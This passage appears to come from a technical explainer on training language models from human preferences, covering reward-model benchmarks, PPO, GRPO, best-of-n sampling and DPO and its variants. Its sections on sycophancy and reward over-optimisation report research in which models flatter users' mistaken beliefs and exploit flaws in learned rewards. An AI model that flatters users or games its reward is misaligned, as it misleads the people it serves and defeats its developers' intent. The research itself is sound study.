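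Noisy labels can also hide improvement. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair, then trained scalar models on these judgements. Accuracy stayed at 59 to 60% when measured against one randomly chosen label per pair, but rose from 66.8% to about 71% on pairs where all three people agreed. The models trained on single labels did as well on these pairs as the model trained only on unanimous pairs, so in this case agreement mattered more for testing than for training. Nie and colleagues caution that factual tasks may need stricter labels.

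Another problem is that held-out pairs usually come from the same period and the same chat models as the training pairs. A reward model that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of choices in that month's batch of prerecorded conversations but only 57.2% in October's. For conversations that annotators held live, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, no better than chance. Adding the October data brought accuracy back to 72.1% for prerecorded conversations and 64.4% for live ones. A team that keeps improving its chat model therefore has to keep collecting comparisons of the new model's replies.

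Benchmarks let teams compare reward models on the same questions. *RewardBench* (2024), an early one, pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results after policy training.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased messages from real users. Most questions have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from the format, because a model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would beat all three bad responses only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

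The benchmark's Ties section has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. A reward model that scores red at 5, green at 2 and brown at 1 has the order right, but policy training would mostly teach the chat model to say red. Training could likewise favor one of ten equally natural ways to comfort a friend.

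Malik and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen responses was 0.87. The benchmark predicted the results of policy training much less well. When they used 17 reward models to train a chat model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Several high-scoring reward models barely improved the chat model because they had been built from a different language model than it had. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a top reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model instead of using the top model directly.

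RewardBench 2 does not test whether a reply sounds like something a person would write. A team training for that would need its own held-out pairs, with annotators judging which reply sounds more human.

### Length, formatting and flattery

A reward model can predict annotators' choices well by relying on features other than quality. If annotators tend to pick longer replies, the model can easily learn to reward length, and policy training will then produce longer replies whether or not they are better. An audit checks the data and the scores for such patterns.

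A team can audit the data by counting surface features in chosen and rejected responses. Nie and colleagues tracked length, formatting, emojis and stock phrases such as "I feel like". They also filtered out pairs based on differences in length or number of emojis, to make the reward model less likely to learn from those features. Emoji use still rose sharply in two later versions of the chat model, and the team had to change its annotation guidelines and training data.

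To check a reward model for style bias, a team can add bullet points or padding to a reply without changing its content and see whether the reward changes. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks that *Sailing by the Stars* covers, tests whether a reward model's scores reflect small changes in content and are unaffected by style. Meta's reward model had a more specific bias, favouring English replies to messages in Hindi, which the team corrected with extra preference pairs. People may also favour wording simply because it is familiar. This typicality bias is harder to detect by counting features.

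Flattery is harder still to separate from quality, because a supportive reply is often a good one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's older preference data. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

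r = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ records a feature of the response, and each α measures how much that feature affects people's choices. This simple model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Its effect on any single pair was small, since no feature changed the probability of a response being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.24. Annotators also favoured truthful responses, so they weren't simply rewarding agreement.

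Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that agreed with the user's mistake above a short correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections gave no explanation, while the flattering replies were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. When the corrections explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored them higher, but the flattering reply still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

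Crowdworkers judging the same kind of pair also tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't allowed to look anything up. They also didn't hold the mistaken belief themselves, so users judging replies to their own messages might be easier to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering in everyday use.

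Preference data only partly explains sycophancy, since Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during that training, but others did not. When Sharma and colleagues gave the reward model an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, it selected less sycophantic replies.

Asking annotators to label flattery directly is harder, because even experts can disagree about it, as they did in *What Users Cannot See*. A reward model trained on such uncertain labels to penalise flattery could also penalise ordinary kindness.

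## Training a model against a learned reward

Training a policy too far against the learned reward produces replies that get high rewards but read badly. The KL penalty limits this by lowering the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model that training started from.

### The objective and its best policy

For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises:

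average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The average is over the replies y that the policy writes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from those of the reference model:

KL(π, π_ref) = sum over all replies of π(y|x) ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The number β sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence between them.

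This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z

Putting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves:

β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, so the total is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same proof.

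Suppose a model can send the rejected applicant only three replies. The probabilities and rewards are invented.

| Reply | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear that." | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| "oh no, the leeds one??" | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Offer to look over the CV | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
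| KL from the reference model | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

At β = 1, the weights before dividing by Z are 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50, 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82 and 0.2 × e² = 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, 2.79, gives the probabilities in the table. Always offering to look over the CV would earn a reward of 2, but its KL is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. The objective would be 0.39, lower than the 0.70 from leaving the model unchanged.

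As β grows, the best policy approaches the reference model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single reply with the highest reward. A small β therefore also reduces variety. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β that works with one reward model may be far too small for another. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the best policy, so the arbitrary constant in Bradley–Terry scores does no harm here.

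The formula also shows how much the starting model matters. If the reference model gives one reply a probability of one in ten and a second reply a probability of one in a million, the second needs a reward about 11.5β higher to become equally likely. A chat model may well give "oh no, the leeds one??" a probability that low. If so, it helps to fine-tune the model on such replies first.

The same exponential formula appears in control theory and in statistical physics, where it is called the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it independently. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it.

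For an interface that chooses between a list and a grid, a program could calculate the best policy directly. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible replies of 20 tokens, which is too many to sum over to compute Z. Developers have to approximate the best policy by sampling replies and scoring them.

### Best-of-n and rejection sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged. It draws n replies, scores them all and shows the user the highest-scoring one. With n = 4, the three replies above would appear with probabilities 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, for an average reward of 1.53.

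Best-of-n has no β, but its distance from the reference model has a known limit:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive this, give each reply a rank v between 0 and 1, the share of the model's replies that score lower. A single random reply is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of n has probability density nvⁿ⁻¹. The KL is the average of ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) over best-of-n replies, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln v. The average of ln v is −1/n, so the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

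The formula is exact if no two replies tie. When the model often repeats itself, the true distance is smaller. In the example, best-of-4 moves 0.56, below the limit of 0.64. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives bounds that account for replies with substantial probability. The formula's limit is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so even a very large search stays fairly close to the original model.

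The drawback of best-of-n is that every reply takes as much computation as n replies. Rejection sampling moves that computation into training by collecting the best replies and fine-tuning the model on them, though some researchers use the name for best-of-n itself. Nie and colleagues took prompts from recent user conversations, chose the most suitable of several models for each prompt and had it write k replies. They kept the highest-scoring reply if its score passed a fixed threshold, and rebuilt the collection for each new version of the chat model. Some of the candidate models had 405 billion parameters, while Meta deployed only 70-billion-parameter models, so the smaller model could learn from replies it might not have written.

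Scores for different prompts aren't comparable, so a fixed threshold could exclude most replies to some kinds of prompt simply because the reward model gives all replies to those prompts low scores.

### PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the model itself. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and video games, and InstructGPT's developers used it for language. After each batch of scored replies, PPO adjusts the probability of every token in them, and the updated model writes a new batch.

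The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished reply. If it predicts 1.0 after "I'm sorry, three in a month" and 1.4 after the policy adds "is rough", then in the simplest version of the calculation those words have an advantage of 0.4, so their probability goes up. The value model thus gives each token its own feedback, although the reward model scores only the finished reply.

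To apply the KL penalty, the algorithm subtracts an amount from the reward for each token. This amount is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Summed over a reply and averaged over many replies, these amounts equal β × KL.

Generating text is expensive, so it is useful to update the policy several times on the same batch. But each update makes the batch a poorer guide to what the policy now writes. PPO deals with this by clipping. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch, and A its advantage. Training maximises the average of:

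min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. For a token that started with probability 0.10, the objective stops increasing once the probability rises above 0.12 if the advantage is positive, or falls below 0.08 if it is negative. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If a token has an advantage of −1 and its probability has risen by 50%, the formula uses −1.5 instead of the clipped −1.2, so training still pushes the probability back down.

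Clipping limits how far the policy moves from one batch to the next, while the KL penalty limits how far it drifts from the reference model over the whole run.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit, largely because of a very low score on one task. Replacing clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the previous policy gave an average of at most 0.74. These results don't show how much clipping helps with language models, which usually start from a competent policy.

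### GRPO

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. The policy generates a group of replies to the same prompt, and the group's mean reward serves as the expected reward. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

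If four replies have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is √((4 + 1 + 0 + 9)/4) = 1.87.

| Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1.07 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.60 |

Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, so an awkward phrase in the best reply becomes more likely along with the rest of that reply. The reply with a reward of 3 has no direct effect on the policy. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but puts the KL penalty in the training objective instead of the reward.

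Rewards of 101, 102, 103 and 106 would give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which suits a reward model whose scores are comparable only between replies to the same prompt. But so would rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. When four replies are almost equally good, dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny and possibly meaningless differences into a strong training signal.

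DeepSeek's researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 replies per question, β = 0.04 and a learned reward model. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K (school problems) and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH (competition problems). These gains show that GRPO can work with a learned reward, but answers to such questions are either right or wrong, unlike a reply to someone who has been turned down for a job. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using GRPO more broadly and says it brought the model closer to human preferences.

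### Cost, stability and control

| Method | Cost | Stability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n replies for every one shown | The model doesn't change, so training can't damage it | Easy to change n at any time; KL has a known limit |
| Rejection sampling | Several replies per training prompt, then ordinary fine-tuning | Similar to SFT | Through the number of replies and the threshold; drift has to be measured |
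| PPO | A value model as well as the policy, reference and reward models | Depends on the value model's accuracy; clipping limits each update | Through β and when to stop; feedback for each token |
| GRPO | No value model, but many replies per prompt | No value model to go wrong; can exaggerate small reward differences | Through β and when to stop; one advantage for a whole reply |

GRPO saves memory but doesn't always reduce total compute. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers often run it with far more replies per prompt than PPO. For a small team, best-of-n is a good first test of the reward model. If people don't prefer the highest-scoring of 16 replies to a random one, the reward model isn't ready for policy training.

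Nie and colleagues describe in detail how one company combined the methods for chat replies, which no program can check. They fine-tuned a Llama model on data that included rejection-sampled replies, made small fixes with DPO, then ran online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on replies it has just written. They first used an online form of DPO for this last step, then switched to GRPO. In an A/B test, the GRPO model had 1.52% higher engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly users engaged with the product.

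The choice of prompts mattered at least as much. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest model rather than older versions raised engagement breadth by 1.6% and engagement depth (the amount of activity among users who engaged at all) by 10.6%. Neither test included PPO, and neither shows which replies people preferred or found more human.

Even when a program checks part of an answer automatically, the rest still requires judgement. A program can check whether a reply has fewer than 20 words, but a model can meet that limit with a useless reply. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes earlier work that dealt with such problems by adding a learned reward model or an AI judge to the automatic checks, which required more memory and computation.

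### When a higher reward makes the output worse

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what its designers wanted. With a learned reward, the flaws are mistakes about what people like. Hacking can happen without any plan by the model. The highest-scoring of 1,000 replies is probably good, but the reward model is also likely to overrate it. As selection becomes stronger, this overrating can outweigh the gain in quality, so the predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

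Measuring overoptimisation directly would take a huge number of human judgements, because people would have to judge the policy at every stage of many runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, set aside 10% for testing, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices for the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

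The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

PPO: d(a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data, and b is unrelated to β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, if the formula holds that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to n = 60,000. That successful prediction makes the formula more convincing than one fitted only after the fact.

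Larger proxy models and more comparisons both raised gold scores. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. PPO needed much more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

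Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the curves. If the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is real, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving into kinds of text that the reward model never learned to score. For example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after longer answers stop being better. They had seen policies write very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

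The experiment does not account for any difference between what annotators choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the curves may not hold for more capable models that actively manipulate the reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods such as DPO. The PPO formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used as the gold score. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop over-optimisation, since the model could still exploit other biases. The correction may even have made over-optimisation worse.

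How much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support is the subject of a newer study by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the maximum KL allowed for the policy. When K is much smaller than ln M, some of the information in the comparisons goes unused, and when K is much larger, the policy risks over-optimising. Ten times as many comparisons would allow K to increase by about 2.3, since ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

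They tested the part of this formula that involves M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score closely followed √(ln M), which grows by only 40% over that range. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores and ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes the two, though it does rule out anything close to linear growth in M.

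The added comparisons always came from new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the result doesn't show the value of judging the same prompts more often. Aouad and colleagues used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies. They didn't train a policy or use human labels.

### Warning signs and remedies

A rising reward shows only that the training algorithm is working as designed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the final model with new human judgements, adversarial prompts and safety tests. Tracking several measures together during a run also helps.

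| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| New human comparisons | No improvement, or a decline, while the reward rises |
| KL from the reference model | A fast rise for little extra reward |
| Reward models trained on different data | One score rises while another falls |
| Reward model's win rate against the previous version | An unusually large win |
| Length, repetition, emojis and stock phrases | A sudden increase |
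| Several replies to the same prompt | They become more alike |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style among the visible results of reward hacking. After V12, a version of Meta's chat model, scored well with a reward model but failed with users, Nie and colleagues decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%. That limit is based on one product and mostly on one failure, so other teams would have to find their own.

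The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. A team can save copies of the policy throughout the run, have people compare their replies, and keep the copy that does best, even if later copies have higher rewards.

A larger β also keeps the policy closer to the reference model, but it may do no more than stopping early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score at a given KL from the reference model stayed the same, although runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy score. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings. Stopping early is more practical because people can choose the stopping point after seeing the replies, while changing β requires another run.

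Using several reward models makes it harder to exploit the mistakes of any one. Suppose two reward models score a padded reply at 5 and 1, and a plain one at 3 and 4. The first model alone would rank the padded reply higher, but the plain reply has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

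Fresh feedback addresses the cause more directly, by training the reward model on the kinds of text the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances of successive rounds add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a run of distance d into k rounds adds bd ln k to the gold score. They had not tested this, and the formula must fail at some point because it implies that the gains grow without limit as rounds are added.

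*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of this process in which each new reward model also trains on 10% older data, so that it retains what it learned before. The current policy then becomes the new reference model, which gives the policy room to keep improving but means the KL penalty no longer limits its total distance from the original model. A team that wants to preserve the original model's writing style would have to measure that distance separately.

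*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends both limiting drift and changing the reward, because weaker optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward and a better reward can still fail under excessive optimisation. Neither measure helps if annotators consistently pick replies that users dislike.

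## Training directly on preferences, without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy by minimising a loss on preference pairs, much as developers train a reward model. It needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't have to generate replies during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method from the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

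### From the best policy to a loss

Solved for the reward, that formula is:

r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z

Nobody can compute Z for a language model, but it cancels, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' rewards and Z is the same for both. Let C be the logarithm of the chosen reply's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and let R be the same quantity for the rejected reply. Then:

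r_chosen − r_rejected = (βC + β ln Z) − (βR + β ln Z) = β(C − R)

The Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen reply wins is therefore σ(β(C − R)), and the loss for the pair is:

loss = −ln σ(β(C − R))

Since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, C and R measure how far each reply's log-probability has moved since training began, regardless of how likely the reply was at the start. β determines how much movement a given preference requires. The predicted chance that the chosen reply wins is 73.1% when the margin β(C − R) is 1, which requires C − R to be 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model.

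Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(−margin). Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight, as they do when training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without this weight.

They also proved that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the arbitrary constant for each prompt. With enough comparisons of every kind of reply, DPO and training with a reward model would lead to the same policy. But real data sets cover few of the possible replies. A reward model can score new replies the policy writes during training, while DPO learns only from the pairs in its data set.

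Suppose an annotator chose "oh no, the leeds one??" over "I'm sorry to hear that." The table shows the loss at β = 0.1.

| | C (chosen) | R (rejected) | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen reply rises, rejected reply falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the middle row, the chosen reply has become about seven times as likely as before. In the last row, it has become about a third as likely, yet the loss is the same.

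### When the chosen reply becomes less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good replies, but the probability can also go to much worse ones, even replies with the opposite meaning. This can happen when the training data consist of a single prompt with one-token answers. An interface that chooses only between a list and a grid can't have this problem, because making one option less likely makes the other more likely. A language model can, because it has an enormous number of possible replies outside the pair.

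*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall on test data and identifies similarity between the two replies as an important cause. A model processes similar replies in similar ways, so an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. This is a problem for style training, where the most informative pairs may differ by only a few words.

Displacement can also make a model break a required format. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes a model that adjusts sound settings through conversation and has to answer in a fixed syntax. With a low β, DPO often produced invalid output. GRPO did this less often because the model wrote its own answers during training and got a reward of −1 for each malformed one.

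A common remedy is to add the SFT loss on the chosen reply, which directly rewards keeping that reply likely. Results are mixed. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit on mathematics, where the chosen replies weren't losing much probability anyway. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the extra term in ORPO, a related method with no reference model. Starting from a fine-tuned model, ORPO won 24.1% of comparisons on a chat benchmark without the term and 13.4% with it.

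### IPO, KTO and online DPO

When annotators disagree about a pair, the DPO loss is lowest at a finite margin, as a reward model's loss is. But most pairs have only one label, which can't show disagreement. For these pairs, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, so a single careless label can change the policy a lot.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) gives the gap a fixed target instead:

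loss = (C − R − 1/(2β))²

At β = 0.1, IPO's target for the gap is 5. The pair in the table has already reached that target, so IPO would leave its gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. If the gap grew to 8, IPO would reduce it toward 5.

In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and IPO on data with artificial labels that favoured longer replies. When these made up 30% of the labels, IPO's replies beat the SFT model's 45% of the time, and DPO's did so 36% of the time. At 50%, the figures were 43% and 35%. GPT-4 judged replies to only 150 prompts, so gaps of this size could be due to chance. A variant called rDPO did better than either, at 57% and 58%, but it also wrote the longest replies.

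When annotators disagree because their tastes differ, IPO doesn't help. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO variants for that case. EM-DPO learns several types of preference and a policy for each, and MinMax-DPO then looks for a policy that limits how much the worst-served group loses.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is useful when paired comparisons are scarce. It trains on single replies labelled good or bad, raising the probability of good replies and lowering that of bad ones relative to a baseline. A thumbs-up button produces this kind of label, while pairs require someone to read two replies to the same message. But a single label reflects the prompt as well as the quality of the reply. People may give a thumbs-down to any reply about a rejected job application because the news is bad.

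The preference pairs in a fixed data set come from the starting model or from other models, and they become less relevant as the policy changes. Online DPO addresses this by having the policy write new replies throughout training. A reward model scores the replies, and the best and worst form a new pair. Online DPO therefore avoids a reinforcement learning algorithm but still needs a reward model or some other automatic judge. A semi-online version writes replies with a copy of the policy that is a few updates old, so that many machines can generate text in parallel.

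Two methods from 2025 change the loss again. Anchored preference optimisation (APO-Zero) treats the two replies separately:

loss = −σ(βC) + σ(βR)

DPO's push to raise the probability of the chosen reply weakens once the rejected reply has become very unlikely. In APO-Zero, the strength of that push depends only on the chosen reply. AlphaPO changes the shape of the function that converts a reply's probability into a reward. Outside researchers have since tested both APO-Zero and AlphaPO.

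### How the methods compare

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They reported that it controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, and matched or beat existing methods on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Later work suggested that these results were less general. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two comparisons from 2024. Carefully tuned PPO came out ahead in one, and in the other PPO had a 2.5% advantage, while better preference data added 8%.

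Differences between the direct methods mostly shrink when one team tunes them all. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight of them on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, the four methods that learn from the gap between two replies scored 19.0 (DPO), 19.1 (IPO), 20.9 (ORPO) and 21.5 (SimPO), each uncertain by about 2 points. The four methods that push each reply up or down separately scored 13.5 to 17.3, with APO-Zero highest. On an easier summarisation task, APO-Zero had the highest score of all eight, 92.6% against DPO's 91.2%. They suggest that training on each reply separately wastes capacity on shifting every score for a prompt up or down. They didn't test KTO, which also learns from replies one at a time.

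*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with 19 alternatives on school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and five runs per method. None of the alternatives, including IPO, KTO, AlphaPO and a version of APO, was significantly better than DPO. ORPO scored highest, 4 points above DPO, a lead that could be real, since five runs can easily miss a modest gain. KTO was trained on paired data in this test, so the result doesn't show how well it learns from single labels.

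The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO. SimPO drops the reference model and divides each reply's log-probability by its length. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends it as the default for most teams. In Li's tests at 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, so a ranking from a small model is evidently a poor basis for choosing a method for a larger one.

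Li also tested reinforcement learning, but only on the smaller models. At 1.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO scored 58.0%, against 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for plain SFT. Two other versions of GRPO did far worse than DPO. On harder competition problems, the five methods Li compared scored within about half a point of each other.

Experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta isolate the effect of fresh data more clearly, because offline and online DPO start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and use the same source of labels. For chat, a reward model ranked replies to real users' prompts, and for mathematics, a program checked the answers. The table's chat and mathematics results come from separate training runs.

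| Training | Chat: AlpacaEval win rate | Chat: Arena-Hard score | Mathematics: Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

Using fresh replies made much more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO, each of which scored higher on one of the two chat benchmarks. AI models judged both benchmarks, and replies grew longer during chat training because the reward model scored longer replies higher. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut mathematics accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while training on chat and mathematics prompts together raised it to 57.3%. DPO runs often diverged suddenly, and the team had to adjust the optimiser to prevent this.

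Evidence from actual users is rarer, though Meta's switch from online DPO to GRPO slightly increased engagement. But *StatLLaMA* (2026), a smaller project that adapted a Llama model to statistics, had several problems with GRPO and got a better balance of results from DPO.

Developers also combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model trained with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and then with DPO. The 8-billion-parameter version used online pairs, and the 70-billion-parameter version used both offline and online pairs.

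### Choosing a method

| What a team has | Reasonable first choice | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Good example replies but no comparisons | SFT | The model also copies the examples' faults |
| Reliable pairs and a small budget | Offline DPO | Falling probability of chosen replies |
| Pairs with many doubtful labels | IPO alongside DPO | Whether people notice any difference |
| Single good or bad labels | KTO | Prompts that attract bad labels whatever the reply |
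| A trusted reward model and computing power for new replies | Online or semi-online DPO, or GRPO | Length, variety and lost skills |
| A program that can check the output | GRPO | Valid output that is useless |
| An interface with a handful of layouts | A fitted reward and a direct calculation of the best policy | Layouts that nobody has compared |

Whatever the method, better data probably helps more than a newer loss. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that the quality of the chosen replies mattered most and that of the rejected ones much less. A pair of stilted replies therefore does little to teach a conversational style, even if the annotator's choice is correct. When the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the chosen replies first and using the result as the reference model. This stage can use a small dataset. In Gorbatovski and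 colleagues' tests, 10% of about 208,000 example conversations gave at least 95% of the full benefit.

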